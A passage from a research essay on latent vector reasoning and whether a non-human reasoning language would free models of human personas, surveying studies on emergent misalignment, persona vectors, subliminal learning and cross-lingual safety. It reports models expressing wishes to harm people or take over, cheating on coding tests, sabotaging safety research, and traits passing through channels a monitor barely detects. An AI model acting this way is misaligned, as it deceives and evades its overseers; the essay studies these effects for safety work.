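| Hybrid agent | Zou and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 88.2% | 87.4% |
| Hybrid agent | Zou and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GAIA | 43.7% | 38.8% |

Replacing all the written steps with vectors has mostly reduced accuracy in mathematics, and using larger models hasn't helped. CODI nearly matched written reasoning on GPT-2 but fell six points behind on a newer model. Coconut was nine points behind on GPT-2 and 23 points behind on Qwen3-14B, though the Qwen3-14B test was harder.

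The designs that keep some words do better, but the hybrid agents' lead in mathematics is well within the margin of error that Zou and colleagues give, about four points either way. Their lead on agent tasks is larger than the margin, though vectors may not account for all of it. Without the reward for using several tools, the 8-billion-parameter agent's score on GAIA fell to 38.8%, the same as the best text agent of that size. On WebWalker, which tests finding information on websites, it kept most of its lead without that reward (41.0% against 32.0%).

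The gains in speed are clearer. On MATH-500, abstract chain of thought used an average of 144 tokens for reasoning and response combined, compared with 1,671 for written reasoning. CODI ran 2.7 times as fast as written reasoning when the written steps were bare equations, and 5.9 times as fast when they were full sentences. Zou and colleagues report costs 2.7 to 3.7 times lower for their hybrid agents.

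Harder problems seem to require reasoning in words. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, the abstract method scored 24.4% using 3,438 tokens, while text reasoning scored 25.6% using 9,343. At most 128 of the abstract method's tokens were symbols, so the other 3,300 or so were ordinary text in the response, where the model probably did much of its reasoning.

### Why developers might switch, or not

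Cost is the most obvious reason to switch. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people pays for every pass through the model, and Hao and colleagues argue that most tokens in a chain of thought only keep the sentences fluent. A silent step takes about as much computation as a written one, so silent reasoning saves money by using fewer steps. Agents that exchange vectors can also skip writing and rereading messages. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that this cuts overhead substantially.

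Vectors may also make better use of scarce training text. Wang and colleagues trained a full-bandwidth model on 400 billion tokens, and it slightly outscored a standard model trained on a trillion tokens on GSM8K. Training it took 28% more computation than ordinary training on the same text, which is worthwhile for a developer who is running out of good text. The standard model scored higher on MATH-500 and in programming. When the full-bandwidth model got extra passes over the prompt or more training, the standard model kept its lead on only one of the programming tests.

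Secrecy is also a commercial motive for having models reason in vectors. AI companies hide their models' chains of thought from customers, partly to stop competitors from copying them. Zou and colleagues point out that other researchers have recovered the hidden text by feeding encrypted traces to a related model, and that vectors would leave no text to steal.

Training is the main obstacle. When a model learns from ordinary text, every token is known in advance, so the hardware can process all the positions at once. A chain of vectors isn't known in advance, and the model has to compute the vectors one after another. Coconut therefore needs n + 1 sequential passes to train on n vectors. That is tolerable for six vectors, but a chain of 1,000 would need 1,001 passes.

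Wang and colleagues found a way to shorten the sequence. They run the whole text through the model in parallel, shift all the top hidden states one position to the right, combine them with the words, and run it through again. With k passes, the model is trained to feed vectors back over k − 1 steps. They spent 75% of training on ordinary single passes, so a developer could start from a normal, partly trained model. When the rest consisted only of double passes, the feedback became unstable over longer stretches. Adding triple passes for just 3% of training fixed this, for unclear reasons. They suspect that the written words help, since they stay the same from pass to pass, and a fully silent chain would have no such fixed input. Looped models can also be hard to train. Geiping and colleagues had two failed training runs before their successful one, and in the first the model ended up with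 the same hidden state for every token.

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms adjust the probability of each step the model took. This works for sampled tokens but not for vectors computed by fixed arithmetic, which have no probability to adjust. Zou and colleagues therefore record the vectors, replay them unchanged and adjust only the probabilities of the written tokens. Wang and colleagues propose similar workarounds for their design but have not trained a model with them.

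Pretraining also gives written reasoning an advantage over vector reasoning. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut only on questions and answers, without written steps, it scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly worse than a model with no intermediate steps (16.5%). DeepSeek's R1-Zero, by contrast, learned to reason at length from rewards alone, because pretraining had already taught it to write sensible steps. CODI, SIM-CoT, the hybrid agents and abstract chain of thought all use written reasoning to get started. A much larger training run might produce good vector reasoning without this help, but none of these experiments has shown that.

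There are smaller practical problems too. Zou and colleagues had to extend existing software to run their agents, and the full-bandwidth design doesn't yet work with multi-token prediction, a common way to speed up text generation by producing several tokens at once. Developers would also find errors and misbehaviour harder to trace.

A developer who wants some of the benefits without most of these drawbacks would probably keep the words and feed vectors back into the model alongside them. OpenAI's Astra may be an example. The public evidence for this compromise comes from models far smaller than those that companies sell. The models had 1 billion parameters in Wang and colleagues' study and at most 14 billion in Zou's.

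## The argument that a non-human language would avoid human personas

Coconut and its successors were designed to make reasoning more accurate or use less compute. Another argument for these designs is that a model that reasoned in a medium other than human language might not acquire bad motives from human writing. This argument applies if a chatbot gets its character from that writing, which includes many deceptive people and murderous robots.

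Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. The closest thing is a comment of a few lines under *Taking the Training Wheels Off*, a post about aligning language models without relying on personas. The commenter observes that people are the easiest agents for an AI to imitate and that people have personas, then wonders about "some kind of neuralise or constructed language". The same comment goes on to doubt the idea, since imitation of humans might still get in where nobody could see it. The post's author replied that the problem was the pretraining data, whatever language the model used afterwards. *neuralese is actually probably good for alignment* defends neuralese at greater length, but mainly because it would allow a different method of training. The premises below therefore combine claims that people have made separately:

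1. Language models learn human and fictional characters from their training text.
2. Some of the bad behaviour of chatbots comes from those characters.
3. Reasoning in human language is what calls the characters up.
4. Reasoning in another language would not call them up.

If all four are true, a model that reasoned in another language would lack one source of bad behaviour. Concluding that the model would be safer also requires assuming that the characters did little good and that nothing worse would replace them.

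Marks and colleagues have a good deal of evidence for the first two premises. Premises 3 and 4 are about language, and the team is unsure whether its theory predicts anything about neuralese.

### Characters inside the model

Premise 1 is easy to accept in a weak form, since a pretrained model can continue a speech by Barack Obama or an argument on a web forum. But the argument works only if the Assistant also comes from what the model learned in pretraining, and post-training could in principle have created it from scratch. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues gave the name "persona selection model" to the view that the Assistant does come from pretraining. On this view, a pretrained model already represents a range of possible characters for the Assistant, and post-training makes some more likely and others less. This view allows the Assistant to learn new skills, such as the format for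 calling a search tool, and its character to vary between conversations.

Some of the evidence comes from how chatbots talk. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A developer is unlikely to have trained for that. But a phrase like "our ancestors" might only be a habit of wording, so evidence from inside the models is stronger.

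Some of the recognisable features in models' hidden states respond both to the Assistant and to characters in stories. Marks and colleagues describe one in Claude Opus 4.5 that activates when the model fails to reveal something it knows and when it reads stories about people concealing their thoughts. A feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds both to a threat to shut the model down and to descriptions of people panicking. These features also affect behaviour. When researchers added the ones for secrecy or sarcasm to a model's hidden states, the Assistant became secretive or sarcastic.

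Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters more systematically. They had three open models play 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and hive, and put the same 240 questions to each role. For every role that a model managed to play, they averaged its hidden states over the responses. Then they looked for the main directions in which these averages differed. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation, which is very few for vectors with thousands of numbers. The first direction was much the same in all three models. It had consultants and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other, and the Assistant sat close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues also measured the difference directly:

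Assistant Axis = average hidden state of the default Assistant − average hidden state over all the roles

Lu and colleagues also ran the same responses through the pretrained version of one of the models, Gemma 2 27B, which is public. They found nearly identical main directions, so the model probably represented differences between characters this way before post-training. This evidence comes from a single model, and the responses were generated by its post-trained version. The directions also explain only 19% to 34% of the variation in hidden states during ordinary chats, and subject matter and wording probably explain most of the rest. Still, the result would be surprising if post-training had created the Assistant from nothing.

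### From bad code to a bad character

The best-known evidence for premise 2 is emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The models then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. In a later experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and said there were 38 US states.

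Marks and colleagues explain these results by asking what sort of character would give the response that the training rewards. Their theory treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant, which the model weighs roughly according to Bayes' rule:

P(character given response) = P(response given character) × P(character) ÷ P(response)

Suppose a model starts with a 5% probability that the Assistant is malicious and 95% that it is well-meaning. A malicious character puts a security hole into a piece of code half the time, and a well-meaning one does it once in a hundred times. After one example of insecure code, the probability of a malicious Assistant is

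(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 0.025 ÷ 0.0345 ≈ 72%

So one example can make an initially unlikely character the most likely one, because that character is 50 times likelier to produce the example. Once the model adopts the malicious character, it also draws on everything else it has learned about malicious people.

The answer depends heavily on which characters the model includes. Careless programmers who mean no harm write most insecure code. If the well-meaning 95% splits into 75% careful and 20% careless, and the careless character writes insecure code 30% of the time, then after one example the probability of the careless character is 65% and that of the malicious one is only 27%. If the trained models had turned out sloppy but friendly, the theory could have explained that just as well. It would be more convincing if it had predicted emergent misalignment in advance.

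The details of the training data do favour malice, though. In a typical example, a user submitted an unfinished program and got back a few lines of code. Those lines always contained a vulnerability. In about one in six examples, the code gave everyone access to a file, though nobody had asked for that. Careless people make mistakes only some of the time, so a long unbroken run of mistakes starts to look deliberate. With the numbers above, ten insecure examples in a row make the malicious character about 41 times as probable as the careless one.

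Real models do not follow the arithmetic this closely. If they did, long training on insecure code would make them malicious almost always, but they misbehave in a minority of their answers. Marks and colleagues themselves think it too strong to say that further training only updates a model's beliefs about who is speaking.

A much better test of the theory is to keep the code the same and change the request. If the user asks for insecure code, a well-meaning character is about as likely to write it as a malicious one, so the probability of malice should stay near 5%. When researchers trained models with such requests, a method called inoculation prompting, the broad misalignment did not appear. This result is hard to explain by the code alone, because the models learned from essentially the same code in both cases.

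Researchers have also found signs of the characters inside models with emergent misalignment. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared the features of GPT-4o before and after harmful training. The feature that most strongly controlled the misalignment, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this feature and better when they weakened it. Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in hidden states, called persona vectors, for traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Training data, an instruction or a few examples in the prompt can each push a model along these vectors. The vector for evil contains smaller features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which respond to pretraining text on those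 subjects.

Marks and colleagues started a response for Claude Opus 4 with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and nothing in Claude's training could plausibly have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the goal must have come from text. Because the researchers had already written that there was a secret goal, the completion is evidence about where a model gets a villain's motives, but it doesn't suggest that Claude had any such goal beforehand.

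### How much bad behaviour the characters explain

Premise 2 is only that some bad behaviour comes from characters, which is well supported. The benefit of getting rid of the characters depends on how much bad behaviour would remain.

Avoiding human personas might leave much of the problem of cheating in place. Marks and colleagues recount that when Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. A persona explains why training on cheating led to the other behaviors, but it isn't needed to explain the cheating itself, because training can teach any model to cheat by rewarding it. Programs that learned chess and Go without human games to imitate became extremely good at pursuing a goal without any human character.

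Deception doesn't require a deceitful character either. Marks and colleagues imagine a model whose developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who knows and lies, or it could learn to switch, for that question only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who sincerely denies knowing. In both cases the user would wrongly believe that the model doesn't know, even though no character lies in the second.

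One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside the Assistant's own turns. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a pleasant probability question, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many such pairs of tasks, the pretrained version typically split close to evenly between the two outcomes. The Assistant's traits may have carried over into the user's turn, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence settles which explanation is right.

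The researchers expect heavier post-training to give models more chances to develop aims that belong to no character. Post-training grew a great deal during 2025, and the theory did not seem to them noticeably worse at predicting behaviour, though they did not measure this. If more of a model's aims come from reward in future, a language free of human characters would remove a smaller share of the problem.

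### What human characters contribute

A model that avoided human characters would also lose the decent ones in human writing. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that learning human language requires learning that a promise binds the speaker and that making an excuse means admitting a standard exists. It contrasts a model that has learned this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI, which makes paperclips because it never considers whether that is a bad idea. However, a model could understand promises without keeping them, as a skilled con man does.

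Stronger evidence suggests that good behavior can generalize in a model as malice does. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained an OpenAI model using reinforcement learning, with 5% of the data made up of conversations that rewarded it for fifteen good traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They trained a comparison model with the same amount of computation on standard data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other people had built or OpenAI already used, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

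In a narrower version, all the extra conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests for cheating in code and for deception in the chain of thought. Models with the broader training also showed less emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained them on bad medical advice, which normally causes it.

This looks like emergent misalignment in reverse, and a good character that the model had already learned would explain it, but Jagadeesh and colleagues did not trace the effect to one. Before the training experiments, they had checked whether OpenAI models that did well on one alignment test also did well on others. The average correlation was 0.107, above chance but far below what one would expect if a single good or bad character determined a model's results on all the tests.

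Human-like characters may also make models easier to inspect. If an Assistant becomes ambitious, paranoid or resentful, auditors know what to look for. They can collect thousands of passages about resentful people, find the patterns these passages produce in the model's hidden states, and train a probe (a small classifier that takes hidden states as input) to detect those patterns when the model is in use. Anthropic already builds probes for deception and for signs that a model has detected it is being tested. Auditors would have no such passages for a motive with no human counterpart, and they might not have a name for it.

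For anyone who wants to escape human personas, I think this is the hardest objection to answer.

 The usual reply is that human decency may not be enough for a machine far more capable than any human.

### Whether decency would survive superhuman ability

A chatbot can do well by acting like Atticus Finch, the upright lawyer in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. *Taking the Training Wheels Off* argues that this may stop working once a model has superhuman abilities. Finch never had such abilities, so nobody knows what he would do with them, and he might have used godlike power badly. In the discussion, the post's author compares relying on such a character to choosing the kindest of thirty preschoolers and working out from that child's values how an adult should live. A more convincing result would be a model that learned only the values of *Beowulf* and, as it grew more capable, concluded on its own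 that animal welfare matters.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument but still predicts that it will fail. The pretraining text contains no real superintelligence, so a model that becomes one has to extrapolate. People who became wiser over centuries would do so by reflecting on their values, whereas a model would do so by being rewarded on huge numbers of programming and mathematics problems. The post argues that there is no reason to expect both processes to produce the same values.

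Commenters under the post reasonably objected that people have no example of a kind superhuman to follow either, so any method of making humans vastly more intelligent would face a similar gap. They also argued that a model is unlikely to suddenly notice that it has become superintelligent and start guessing how such a being behaves. The traits that training has strengthened all along, including any hidden bad ones, would probably carry over. And developers might not need to align a superintelligence directly if trustworthy systems of roughly human ability could do the safety research first.

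Pachocki's more immediate worry in *An Alien Mind* (2026) is that a model that starts with good character can be trained so much on very hard goals that it learns to bend its good-sounding thoughts until they permit whatever the goal requires. Pachocki believes this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

These are serious reasons not to depend on good characters forever, but they don't favour a non-human language. A model that reasoned in vectors would go through the same training on hard goals, and it would have no examples of superhuman goodness either. *Taking the Training Wheels Off* proposes experiments on the data instead. Developers might filter one virtue out of the pretraining text and see whether alignment methods could restore it, or pretrain a model on as much bad behaviour as possible and see how far they could repair it. The author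 does not yet know how to run the first experiment, which would need a virtue that is self-contained and easy to spot in text. Removing all morality from the data would not be enough, since even textbooks and well-written code reflect the helpfulness of the people who wrote them.

### Changing the character while the reasoning stays readable

If the problem is that models have learned from HAL 9000 and the Terminator, developers can give them better examples. Marks and colleagues recommend writing stories about AIs that behave admirably and adding them to the pretraining text, or training on them in a separate phase afterwards, as Anthropic has done. The stories can include traits that are rare in fiction, such as comfort with shutdown or cooperation with many copies of oneself. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by varying how often descriptions of good and bad AI behaviour appeared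 in pretraining text. More descriptions of either kind shifted the finished assistant's behaviour in the same direction.

People disagree about how much such text matters. In *the void*, an essay on the history of the Assistant, nostalgebraist (2025) suggests that people who keep writing about AI turning against humanity may help to bring that character about. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that such discussions might shift the balance between a good and a bad persona by a couple of bits, which post-training would far outweigh. Two bits multiply the odds by four, which would raise a 5% probability of malice to about 17%. The single piece of insecure code in the earlier example shifted the odds by 5.6 bits. Another commenter, Vivek Hebbar, doubted that training is Bayesian enough for such calculations and thought Hubinger's point reduced the worry by half at best. The experiment by Tice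 and colleagues gives Hebbar some support, since the effect persisted after post-training.

Developers can also pay attention to what each training example implies about the Assistant. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to keep its system prompt confidential. It could reward the answer "I do not have a system prompt", or an answer that admits to having one and declines to reveal it. Neither answer reveals the prompt, but Marks and colleagues expect the first to teach the model that the Assistant is a liar.

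Inoculation prompting applies the same idea to behaviour that developers can't fully prevent. Some coding tests will always have loopholes, and a model that finds them will earn reward for cheating. Anthropic found that if it explicitly asked for the cheating during training, the model did not develop the desire for world domination. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to act by playing a bully in a school play and one who learns to bully by being praised for it. The method is easy to apply and doesn't alter the chain of thought. But developers have to know roughly what kind of cheating to ask for, and the model may still learn how to cheat.

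Rewarding good traits directly, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did, doesn't require foreseeing loopholes, but it depends on which situations the training covers. Pachocki gives the example of an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, in which the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of their training.

All of these methods try to give the Assistant a better character, but a model may not stay in that character. Lu and colleagues found that models drift away from the Assistant when users are emotionally vulnerable or the conversation turns to the model's own nature. In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Their remedy, activation capping, checks where the hidden state lies along the Assistant Axis and pulls it back when it leaves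 the normal range. This reduced harmful responses without making the models less capable. Because it acts on hidden states directly, it works whatever language the model reasons in, though it needs a map of where the characters lie among those states.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical change in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would have no character to improve, because it would not act in the world or imitate people. It would form theories that explain its data and answer questions with probabilities. It would treat each sentence in its training text as something a person wrote for reasons the system should try to explain, so a villain's speech would be evidence about villains. Its theories could be statements that people can read. The proposal addresses the same problem as the argument for neuralese, but it changes what the model learns to do with human text instead of changing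 the language. It would also mean giving up the agents that companies most want to sell, so Bengio's group suggests also using a Scientist AI to check the actions of ordinary agents, which would still have personas.

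## Whether a persona depends on the language of reasoning

Unlike the Scientist AI proposal, the argument for neuralese depends on the premises that reasoning in human language evokes the characters (premise 3) and that reasoning in another language would not (premise 4).

### Translating the training text

Suppose a company translates every document in its training corpus into an invented language and pretrains a model only on the translations. The text still includes a ship's computer that locks an astronaut outside, a con man who writes to lonely widows, and a nurse who stays late with a dying patient. The model still has to work out what the con man wants in order to predict his next letter. When the developers then train it to play an assistant, it has the same range of characters to draw on as a model pretrained on the original documents.

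This conclusion holds exactly for a simple substitution of tokens. A model receives each token as a position on a list, and the vector for each position starts out as random numbers. If the company shuffles the list before training, so that "knife" and "river" swap places, training is as likely to produce any given model as it would have been without the shuffle, except that the rows in the model's embedding table will be in a different order. A language with its own grammar changes more than the order of the tokens, and might make some stories easier to predict than others, but the text still contains the villains' aims.

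Translation could remove some cues to a persona. The model trained on archaic bird names began to answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century because of the wording. In a language with exactly one word for each bird, that training data would have pointed to no particular century. Premise 3 is right about such cases, but content usually reveals a character too. Owain Evans, director of the research group Truthful AI, described an example in an interview with Qureshi (2026). His team trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite soup and a favourite composer. No single fact identified anyone, but together they fitted Adolf Hitler. The model began to call itself Hitler and to talk about reclaiming territory for Germany, although the training data contained nothing about politics. Translating the data into Lojban would preserve all 90 facts, so a model could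 still infer the character from them.

### Learning a language from reward alone

A developer who wants a model without these characters therefore has to train it without human text. The simulated cars that learned to signal to each other at an intersection had no human text to learn from, and neither did the programs that taught themselves chess and Go.

If a system learns a language from reward alone, nobody else shares that language. The system would form symbols for whatever distinctions helped it get more reward, and none of them need correspond to a word like "poison". A model learns what "poison", "promise" and "password" mean from human text, and the same sentences teach it about poisoners and promise-breakers. This leaves the argument for neuralese with a dilemma, because a language that gets its meanings from human text also brings in the characters from that text, while people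 don't know what a language without those characters, learned only from reward, means.

Narrow subjects are a partial exception. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can follow the moves of a self-taught chess program. A system trained only on formal proofs would also write in a language that people can check, and it would have hardly any character. In both cases, rules outside the system fix what the symbols mean. No such rules exist for negotiating a contract or noticing that a customer is upset. Even in chess, people can follow the program's moves but can't read the calculations behind them.

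### Changing the medium after pretraining

The most important case in practice is a model that learns from human text first and learns to reason in vectors later, as Coconut, CODI and the hybrid agents did. Such a model would know what "poison" means, and perhaps its vector reasoning could use that knowledge without involving the characters.

Marks and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. A model that can simulate thousands of people pursuing their goals already has flexible machinery for pursuing goals, and they expect training to adapt that machinery before it builds new machinery. They compare this to evolution, which reshaped the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates. They also cite a study in which under 1% of the features examined were specific to the post-trained model. Such features often concern typical chatbot behavior, such as refusing requests or answering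 questions about the model's emotions.

How much post-training can add is still unsettled. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues mention, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, which suggests that a private code is hard to learn after pretraining. In another, small models learned to solve difficult chess puzzles, seemingly from scratch. Very long training on reasoning in vectors might therefore replace much of what a model learned from text. But an agent that negotiates, teaches or sells has to predict what other people will do, so training on such work would tend to preserve its ability to model people, even if other abilities were lost.

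Researchers could test this directly by training two similar models, one that reasons in words and one that reasons in vectors, to write insecure code, then comparing how often each behaves maliciously outside coding. They could also check where the second model's hidden states lie along the Assistant Axis while it reasons in vectors. Experiments with other channels that carry almost no human language give some idea of what to expect.

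### Traits in strings of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls. They asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers and threw away any answer that contained anything but numbers. They then trained the student, a second copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining answers. After training, the student often named the owl as its favourite animal. Researchers call this effect subliminal learning.

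The strength of subliminal learning depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a student on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when training could adjust all of its parameters freely, and 87% of the time when training worked through a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that can change each table of parameters in only one direction. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded from a related pattern that the effect was a by-product of such adapters, known as LoRA. But Feng and colleagues found that other ways of restraining the student, such as penalising large changes to its parameters, also strengthened the effect, as did giving it more distinct examples.

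Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, worked out much of the mechanism by comparing two vectors:

teacher's vector = average hidden state with "You love cats" − average hidden state with a neutral instruction

student's vector = average hidden state after training − average hidden state before training

The two pointed in very similar directions. When the researchers kept the instruction but removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, a student trained on those numbers showed almost none of the preference. Undoing the student's shift along its vector removed more than half of the preference. Of the 16 animals, most of those that a student could learn to prefer were ones where adding the teacher's vector to an untrained copy also changed the copy's favourite animal.

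So the preference existed as a direction in the hidden states, much like the persona vectors for evil and flattery, and numbers were enough to pass it on. This counts against premise 4. A model whose intermediate steps contain no words can still have a trait that it learned from words, and those steps can carry enough information to recreate the trait in a copy. The student already knew about cats from human text, so the numbers only pointed to something it had learned, but a pretrained model that switched to vectors would also have learned from human text first.

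A preference for cats is also much simpler than the persona of a villain with plans. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the animal experiments can't distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's preference from one that has only acquired the concept of the animal. But students can acquire more than animal preferences or concepts. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was 97.6% accurate at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A student trained on these answers improved at letter counting by 16.8 percentage points. A student from a different family of models got 9.5% right, about the same as its control (9.3%).

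Blank and colleagues explain this dependence on a shared model by separating two effects of a vector. Adding the vector for cats makes any model talk more about cats, but it also slightly shifts which numbers the model chooses, in a way specific to that model. Once the filter has removed the mentions of cats, only the shift in numbers is left, and it doesn't carry over to a different model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much a teacher and student must have in common for subliminal learning to occur. They used small open models, including 160-million-parameter Pythia models, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows the share of students that favoured the target animal more than every control did, and the typical increase among those students.

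| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can therefore transfer between models that don't share an origin, but far more weakly. This is a problem for oversight, because a channel can carry a trait that a copy of the model picks up easily but a different model, such as an independent monitor, barely picks up. A reasoning model's own vectors might well carry traits in the same way.

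Some of the signal is in how often the teacher uses each number, which makes it easier to find. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% remained in four OLMo models. An auditor could sometimes detect a difference in frequencies by counting, but would still have to work out that it was related to cats.

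### Characters from yes and no

Subliminal learning changes a model's parameters. In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Radmard (2025) tested whether a model can pick up a character from an almost empty channel without training, just by processing a conversation.

Radmard first instructed a model to give either good or dangerous advice on one subject, such as medicine, and let it answer some questions. Then he asked it nonsense questions, such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?", and recorded how strongly it leaned towards "yes" or "no". He kept the questions whose answers best distinguished the good adviser from the dangerous one. He then started a new conversation containing only these questions and one adviser's answers, and measured whether the model assigned more probability to the safe or the dangerous advice he had generated earlier. For comparison,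 he repeated this with random answers to the same questions.

In most cases the model moved towards the adviser that had produced the answers. Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, did so for every subject tested, and answers from an adviser who was dangerous on one subject also affected the others. Twenty such answers would hold at most 20 bits, little more than one ordinary token. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* stresses that both advisers were asked identical questions, so only the pattern of answers could carry the information.

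Llama 3.1 8B's financial advice, however, hardly responded to the answers. When Radmard removed the instruction before collecting the answers but left the dangerous advice in the conversation, the Mistral model's answers unexpectedly shifted its later behavior in the opposite direction. He suggests that the model had taken on a defensive character after finding bad advice it couldn't explain. He also chose the questions to maximize the effect and measured probabilities instead of what the model said, so the effect may be small in an ordinary conversation.

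Very little information is enough to tell a model which character it is playing. A chain of thought in invented symbols, or in vectors with hundreds of usable bits each, could easily hold that much. Although "yes" and "no" are English words, their meaning does not mark a speaker as dangerous when they are answers to nonsense.

### The same concepts in different human languages

Human languages allow another test. If particular words evoke the characters, a model's character should change when the words change but the meaning doesn't.

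Much of a model's processing doesn't depend on which language it is given. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that models form representations shared between languages even when English doesn't dominate their training text. The output language depends mainly on a small set of features in the late layers. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) followed three multilingual models through pretraining and found that neurons that had served one language came to serve several. These shared representations also affect answers. In *Can you map it to English?* (2025), researchers took Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state for a question in English and inserted it while the model processed the same question in another language. From about layer 17 of 32, this was enough to steer the model towards the right answer.

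Traits also carry over between languages. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports that parameter changes learned from English dialogue also shifted the personalities of a Korean and a Chinese model in the intended direction. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* describes a test of whether the broad misalignment that follows narrow bad training stays in the language of that training. The researchers trained Tiny Aya models (3.35 billion parameters) on bad examples in English, then tested them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. The misalignment appeared in all eight languages and was strongest in those whose internal representations overlapped most with a direction for misalignment that the languages seemed to share.

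That is hard to reconcile with a strong version of premise 3. A model that learned to be malicious in English was also malicious in Yoruba. Yoruba has a different vocabulary and grammar and far less training text, so what it shared with English must be inside the model.

### Where the language makes a difference

Still, models do not behave identically in every language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the work on the Assistant Axis in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B. They used 30 roles in each language and compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

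The average similarity to the English axis was 0.743. Spanish was closest at 0.911 and Swahili furthest at 0.378, while two separate measurements in English scored 0.969. Measurement error explains only a little of this, since two separate measurements in Swahili agreed at 0.886. The axis matched English better in languages with more text on the web:

| Share of web pages | Number of languages | Average similarity to the English axis | Responses that fully played the role |
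|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 82.4% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 68.4% |
| Under 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 37.9% |

In languages with little training text (the last column), the model played every kind of character less well, including the Assistant. Using such a language to escape human personas might therefore weaken the Assistant too. The model's default state in these languages lay further from the Assistant's end of the English axis and nearer to the role-playing end, and earlier research had found that harmful requests succeed more often in them. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) likewise found that prompts in these languages connect only weakly to the representations of harm that a model learns from English safety training.

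A newly invented language would have no pages on the web. If the pattern extends that far, a model reasoning in it would probably keep a less distinct version of its human characters and lose some of the Assistant's safety training. Swahili is an imperfect stand-in for vectors, because a developer could train a model to reason in vectors for billions of steps. Still, the developer would have to repeat the safety training in the new medium or check that it had carried over.

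Activation capping pulls a drifting model back towards the Assistant, but Lu and colleagues set its threshold in English. Yoo and colleagues also found that capping at that threshold would alter the default Assistant in all 30 other languages, most of all in those with the least text. Capping could work on a model that reasoned in vectors, but developers would have to recalibrate it.

The English axis was still useful in other languages, however. Yoo and colleagues gave the model harmful requests in nine languages, each with an instruction to play an amoral character. Pushing the model's hidden states towards the Assistant cut the share of clearly helpful answers from 51% to 23%. Pushing the opposite way along a language's own axis raised harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than doing so along the English axis.

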